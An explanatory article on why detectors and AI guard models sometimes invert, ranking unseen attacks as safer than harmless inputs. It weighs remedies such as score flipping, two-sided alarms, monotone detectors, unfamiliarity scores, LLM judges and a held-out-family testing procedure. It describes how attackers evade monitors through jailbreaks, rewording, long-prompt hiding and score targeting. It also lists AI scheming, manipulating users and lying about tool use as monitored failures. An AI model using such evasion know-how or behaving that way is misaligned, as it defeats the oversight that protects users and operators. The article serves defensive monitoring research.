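| Log-likelihood | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.506 | 0.893 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (token version) | GPT-5.4 | 0.628 | 0.854 |

Reversing the log-rank score everywhere would have raised the first AUROC only to 0.532. The local correction does much better because it reverses the score only where the original direction fails. However, Kempton and colleagues trained the correction on labelled text from the same dataset and generator as the test. Its result shows how much information an average can hide, but not that anyone could choose the right directions for an unseen generator.

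Using test labels to decide whether to flip a detector's score makes flipping look much more useful than it is. Flipping Deep Isolation Forest's score on the Bitcoin transactions would raise its AUROC to 0.779, above the 0.745 of the best detector in that comparison. Another existing detector scored 0.112 and would reach 0.888. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* calls flipping this way an "oracle operation" because it requires the labels that the detector is supposed to predict. The paper leaves the flipped scores out of its main results.

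Its own detector is designed to choose the better of two basic scores without labels. On Elliptic++, an expanded version of the Bitcoin data, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.302 and 0.725, and a rule based on the shape of the network picked the better one. But the researchers set the rule's cutoffs while working on these same benchmarks, and they don't claim that the cutoffs would suit other networks.

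### An alarm at both ends

An operator who can't tell which inputs' scores to flip could raise an alarm for unusually high or low scores, as the typicality test does for likelihoods. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for both attack families follow bell curves with the same spread. AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.20 then correspond to average scores of 2.33 for the known family and −1.19 for the new one. The table compares four alarms, each with a false positive rate of 5%.

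| Alarm goes off when the score is | Known attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.645 | 75% | 0.2% |
| Below −1.645 (the flip) | Almost none | 32% |
| Above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 64% | 22% |
| Above 1.75 or below −2.33 | 72% | 13% |

The evenly split alarm in the third row loses 11 percentage points of recall on the known family and gains 22 on the new one. It catches more attacks overall than the original alarm if more than a third of attacks are new. The last row allows 1% of harmless items to set off the lower alarm and 4% to set off the upper one. This split lowers recall on the known family by about 3 points and still catches about one in eight new attacks, so it may suit an operator who expects few inverted attacks.

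Under these assumptions, ranking items by their distance from the harmless average gives an AUROC of *A*² + (1 − *A*)², where *A* is the original AUROC. That is 0.905 for the known family and 0.68 for the new one. The pooled AUROC is 0.79, up from 0.575 with the original score. The formula never gives less than 0.5, but it holds only if attacks vary as much as harmless items do.

An attacker could respond by aiming for scores near the harmless average. If the attacker can keep scores normally distributed around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, almost none of the attacks set off either alarm. The attacks are then closer to the average than most harmless items are, so the two-sided score is also inverted, with an AUROC of only 0.13.

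Still, moving a score into the middle is harder than pushing it as low as possible. The attacker has to know roughly where harmless scores lie and avoid going too low, whereas a one-sided alarm never flags a low score. The two-sided alarm could catch someone who lowers scores without knowing where to stop. It is slightly worse against someone who lowers them only just enough, because raising the upper threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 lets through attacks that score between those values.

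### Repairing part of the curve

The classical view in ROC analysis is more favourable to flipping. In his widely used 2006 introduction, Fawcett describes a classifier below the chance line as having useful information but applying it incorrectly.

Flach and Wu (2005), in *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*, flip the score over only part of a detector's range. An ROC curve can be above the chance line overall and still have a concavity, where a point lies below the straight line between two others. The detector ranks items in that range of scores worse than chance, so their method reverses the order of those items.

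Suppose a detector catches 50% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, 55% at a rate of 40%, and 90% at a rate of 50%. Lowering the threshold to move from the 10% rate to the 40% rate adds 30 percentage points of false positives and only 5 of recall. Lowering it further, to the 50% rate, adds 10 points of false positives and 35 of recall. If the operator reverses the order of the scores across this whole range, the scores from the second step come first, and the detector catches 85% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. With straight lines between the points on the ROC curve, the reversal adds 0.10 to the AUROC.

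Flach and Wu tested the method on 23 public datasets. With naive Bayes classifiers and two separate sets of validation data, the method significantly improved results on more than half of the datasets and worsened them on one.

These repairs assume that the labelled data used to find the dent resemble the data the detector will later score. This is reasonable for a fixed task with a steady supply of labels, but with new threats, the labelled data contain no examples of the attacks that cause the inversion. The classical view also treats all attacks as one group, so it offers no single reversal that works for two attack families when the detector scores above chance on one and below chance on the other.

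### Reporting only the better direction

Some researchers avoid choosing a direction by reporting whichever is larger, *A* or 1 − *A*. This "orientation-free" AUROC is never below 0.5, so it hides every inversion. In the earlier example, it would be 0.95 for the known family and 0.80 for the new one, an average of 0.875. The detector's actual average is 0.575, or 0.425 with its score flipped.

Orientation-free AUROC also makes useless scores look informative. With ten attacks and ten harmless items, a score unrelated to the label has an average AUROC of 0.50 but an average orientation-free AUROC of about 0.61.

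Choosing a direction can be legitimate when researchers are exploring what a model's internals contain. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that perfect separation can run either way, depending on the direction chosen. A detector in use needs a fixed direction because the direction determines which end of the scale sets off the alarm.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) take a more careful approach in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. They measure how uncertain a language model is about each next token as it reads a prompt, and whether that uncertainty tends to rise or fall. Falling uncertainty indicates a harmful prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, while rising uncertainty does in Gemma-7B. They estimate the direction for each model on held-out data and keep it fixed for every test on that model, so their "directional" AUROC can still fall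 below 0.5 if the trend reverses on one set of prompts.

But the direction does not carry over between all models, so a developer who used the Llama setting on Gemma would reverse every result.

Reporting both values is more informative than reporting only the larger one. The fraud comparison reports both for four of its inverted results, with the original AUROC as the official figure and the reversed one marked as a diagnostic. Reporting both requires a measure that reflects ranking, which many evaluations leave out. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or malfunctioning agents and found that only four reported any measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

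## What makes a detector less likely to invert?

Flipping a score can repair an inversion only after someone has found it, but developers can also try to prevent inversions in advance. In the AUROC formula for weighted scores, a detector inverts when *w·D* falls below zero, where *w* is the vector of weights and *D* is the vector of each cue's gap between attacks and harmless items. Developers can't control the gaps in future attacks, but they can restrict the weights, train on more varied data so that the weights depend less on any one shortcut, or add a second detector that uses different cues.

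### Weights that never go below zero

Adding innocent words to spam works because the filter gives some words negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained detectors in which every weight is zero or more. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if a message contains feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

*s*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0

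If a spammer only adds features, no *x*ᵢ goes down, so the altered message *x′* satisfies

*s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) ≥ 0

A detector is monotone if adding features to an item never lowers the item's score. If an attacker can only add content, each altered attack scores at least as high as the original and so outscores at least as many harmless items. The AUROC therefore can't fall below its value on the unaltered attacks.

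The drawback is that the detector can no longer use evidence that an input is harmless. Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative versions of two malware detectors and two spam filters, and attacked them with full knowledge of their weights.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Attacks that evade, ordinary | Attacks that evade, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
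| Malware, neural network on raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words to each message got every message past one ordinary spam filter, and four words were enough for the other. But the non-negative version of the first filter was 14 points less accurate, and its AUROC on unaltered email fell from 0.971 to 0.835.

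The 0.6% in the first row arose because the guarantee applies to the features a detector receives, and some of these can decrease when content is added to a file. The neural network pads every file to a fixed length, and it had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. A longer file needs less padding, so adding content to a small file removed padding that had counted against it.

### Which features can attackers only add?

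In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) sorted the features of Windows programs by how easily a malware author could change them. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can easily switch to others. They kept the library functions a program imports, because malware usually needs the ones it uses. They set a feature to 1 if a program lacks a given trusted company's digital signature, because an attacker can easily remove a signature but would struggle to obtain one.

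On programs newer than the training data, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector, both at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector also lacked some of the ordinary detector's features, which accounts for some of this loss.

Using both detectors recovers most of the loss. When Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either detector did, they caught 73% of malware at about the same false positive rate. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and none of the changes they considered easy could hide those programs.

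Microsoft has used monotone models in its Defender antivirus since late 2018, running them alongside its ordinary models because they catch less malware overall. Its monotone models ignore certificates. Microsoft says attackers often get trusted certificates by impersonating real businesses, and it describes malware that carries them, including the ransomware LockerGoga. Incer and colleagues counted only signatures from well-known companies, which are harder to get, but a monotone detector's security still depends on correctly judging what attackers can change.

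*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to logs of what a program does as it runs, so that further log entries can only make the program look more malicious.

Newer designs lose less accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. A text model turns each feature of an app, such as permission to send text messages, into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into 200 values. For each of the 200 values, the detector keeps the highest that any feature produced, then combines these maximums using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but can't lower it. Because the text model can read any feature name, the detector can also use features that first appeared after training.

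Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them monthly with 400 new labels. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. MalSets, which is monotone, scored 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the monotone constraint. An older monotone detector made of decision trees scored 23.9%, compared with 38.1% for its unconstrained counterpart. An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code evaded the unconstrained version of MalSets about 96% of the time and never evaded MalSets itself.

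### What a monotone detector can still get wrong

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or replace content. A spammer can write a new message without the suspicious words, and a malware author can compress or encrypt a program to hide its contents. Herzog and colleagues leave the removal of malicious features as an open problem. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that monotone detectors resisted insertions better, but that detectors trained to resist both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attacks.

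Monotone detectors are less suitable for prompts because someone who softens or encodes a blunt request replaces the suspicious text instead of adding to it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that every robust malware detector is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. The hard part is finding features that attackers can't easily remove, and rewording can remove almost any feature based on particular words.

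A monotone detector can also invert on a completely new threat. Suppose 40% of harmless messages contain at least one feature with a positive weight, and the new attacks contain none. Each attack scores below 40% of harmless messages and ties with the other 60%, so the AUROC is 0.30. More generally, if a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, every monotone detector scores the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it used every feature.

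Requiring non-negative weights prevents the inversion in the earlier example of correlated cues, where training gave the real cue a negative weight. The constraint makes that weight zero, and the AUROC on the training data falls slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. If the shortcut then disappears, the detector performs at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, instead of inverting to 0.30. But the constraint doesn't help when a shortcut with a positive weight becomes more common in harmless traffic than in attacks.

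### An alarm for unfamiliar inputs

A second detector that flags anything unlike the training data might catch new attacks that the first one scores as safe. This is hard to test with released guard models because their developers have trained them on so many known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They describe their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

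They added two measures of unfamiliarity. Perplexity measures how surprising the words of a conversation are, on average, to a language model trained on harmless conversations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the conversation's activations are from the average for harmless conversations, relative to how much they normally vary in each direction. The combined score is

guard score + λ × unfamiliarity

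They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, without using any examples of the seven new failures. The table shows recall for a 9-billion-parameter guard model, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both measures of unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
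| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. Adding the measures of unfamiliarity raised its average recall on the seven new types of failure from 31.3% to 39.2%. Feng and colleagues report a rise from 39% to 45% because their averages also include the familiar unsafe conversations. Even with the added measures, the model missed nearly all the insecure code and deception about tools.

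Feng and colleagues attribute the tool failures to a shortcut. In the training data, tool calls always succeed and appear in conversations labelled safe, so the guard model learns to treat them as safe. Perplexity doesn't help much here because it averages over the whole conversation, so a single false claim about a tool hardly changes it.

The result for insecure code might be an inversion. If the guard's score carried no information, the guard would have flagged about 20 of the 1,998 examples at this threshold, but it flagged none. Insecure code was therefore less likely than ordinary harmless conversation to get a very high score. We can't tell how the rest of the scores compare without an AUROC, and secure code would be a fairer baseline than conversation.

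The main drawback is false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 of these conversations to the harmless reference data, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6% and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same. They didn't test whether this also made attacks written in Swahili harder to detect, which seems likely.

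Adding an unfamiliarity detector still takes much less compute than using a larger guard model. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both measures caught 29.9% of the new failures on average, while one with 32 billion parameters and neither measure caught 28.5%. But an unfamiliarity detector can also invert, as the likelihood detectors did on house numbers, so it needs to be checked separately.

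### Does more varied training data help?

If a shortcut points towards danger in some attack families and away from it in others, training a detector on all of those families should reduce the shortcut's weight. Training truth probes on both affirmative and negated sentences had this effect. It is less clear how much such training helps with attack families that are not in the training data.

Feng and colleagues tested this by training one guard on six of the seven failures and testing it on the seventh. Some of the failures resemble each other, so the researchers also trained a separate guard on each of the six and counted how many test items at least one of these guards caught. If the single guard did better, the improvement would come from training on varied failures together. It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. The comparison is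 slightly unfair to the single guard, because six guards that each flag 1% of harmless conversations can flag up to 6% between them.

A detector may also need new training data because its users behave differently from the people in the original data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect cyberattack requests mostly on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. They tested the probes on long prompts with a harmful request hidden among several codebases. They also tested them on known jailbreaks, conversations that gradually became malicious, and requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

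| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Gradual attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
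| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token, so a short request barely changes the score of a 900,000-token prompt. It flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts, which looks more like a failure to tell them apart than inversion, although the study reports no AUROCs.

Training the attention probe on long prompts solved most of this problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The fourth probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts. It averages the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average, so text added after a harmful request can't lower the result.

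Taking a maximum has the same drawback here as in a monotone malware detector, because longer harmless prompts have more chances to produce a high score. One probe that added up 20 separate maxima flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The ten-token version avoided this, but it was hardly better than the attention probe at catching rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

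### Learning from a handful of examples

When a new threat first appears, developers may have only a few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. They added either the same number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For the five best probes, the larger negative set raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks.

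Most of this benefit disappeared when the email probes were tested on text messages. AUROC rose by only 0.012, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 3 percentage points. Extra examples of ordinary email help a probe recognise ordinary email, but they can't show which cues will still indicate spam in text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Modest amounts helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance got worse, probably because the probes learned the language model's style as a new shortcut. Real examples of a new threat are therefore valuable even in very small numbers, but synthetic copies and extra harmless data can't replace examples from other families.

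### A general language model as judge

Developers can also ask a general language model whether an input is dangerous. Nobody has trained the model on a particular collection of attacks, so it is less likely to have learned that collection's shortcuts.

Results from BELLS, a 2025 benchmark by Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn for systems that screen prompts, support this approach. Specialised products recognised some known jailbreaks but sometimes detected almost none of the harmful questions that were plainly worded or encoded. Asking a general model whether the question was harmful worked much better overall. The near-zero detection rates don't show whether the specialised products were inverted, blind or using the wrong threshold.

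The Gemini study is newer, and its results are closer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error of any single detector (counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks), at 2.04% compared with 2.38% for the best probe. Flash was much better than the four probes in the table at catching gradual and rewritten attacks, but it missed more known jailbreaks than three of those four probes. It also flagged 14% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity, twice as many as the ten-token probe. A smaller model, Flash Lite, missed 55% of long attacks. All these judges are 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

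The judges in MOOD did much worse. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned six small models to follow instructions and had them score how well each conversation followed a written set of principles. One caught 13.6% of the new failures on average, and the other five caught no unsafe conversations, new or familiar. These models gave some harmless conversations very bad scores, so flagging only 1% of harmless conversations required an extremely strict threshold. The low recall therefore doesn't mean the judges scored unsafe conversations better than harmless ones.

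Earlier tests also suggest that general judges are less prone to inversion than specialised classifiers. The language-model judge that missed most hidden instructions still tended to score them above harmless text, and the prompted monitor for AI agents worked on a benchmark where every trained detector failed. General judges still need a threshold set for each use, and they cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as Kramár and colleagues' probes. Screening prompts with a probe first saves most of that cost, but brings back the risk of inversion.

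### A testing procedure

None of these remedies rules out inversion, so developers also need a test that can detect it.

1. Hold out whole attack families. Remove every example of a family from training, including paraphrases and other datasets that use the same technique. Compare the attacks with harmless items from the same source and in the same format.
2. Report the AUROC and its 95% interval separately for each family. Count variations on one request as one example when calculating the interval, and correct for the number of families when singling out the worst.
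3. Check the sign before setting a threshold. If an interval lies entirely below 0.5, check the labels and code, then find out which cue has reversed.
4. Set the threshold using harmless traffic from the place where the detector will run, then report recall for each family.
5. Repeat the test whenever the monitored model changes, even if the detector stays the same.

The second step doesn't need many attacks if harmless items are plentiful. With ten independent attacks and normally distributed scores, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.94. That interval is entirely above 0.5, so ten attacks are enough to show that the detector does better than chance. If the measured AUROC is 0.60, it takes about 30 attacks for the interval to exclude 0.5.

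The fifth step matters most for probes, because further training can change a model's activations without changing the probe's weights. Refitted probes need the same test, and so do scores trained on which attacks succeed, because a new model may be vulnerable to different attacks. The geometric measure that predicts whether a probe will transfer can't replace this test, because it also needs labelled examples of the new threat.

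Passing the test is weak evidence of how a detector will handle a threat that nobody has sampled. If a detector inverts on none of twelve held-out families, up to 22% of future families could still cause inversions, at 95% confidence, assuming they are random draws from the same population. With 30 families, the limit would be about 10%. Even these limits are too optimistic, because attackers try many techniques and keep the ones that work.

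Operators can look for such threats by checking a random sample of the traffic that the detector scores as safe. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a new kind of attack, and the detector gives all these attacks very low scores. A random sample of 10,000 low-scoring prompts would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, but a person or another detector would still have to recognise it.
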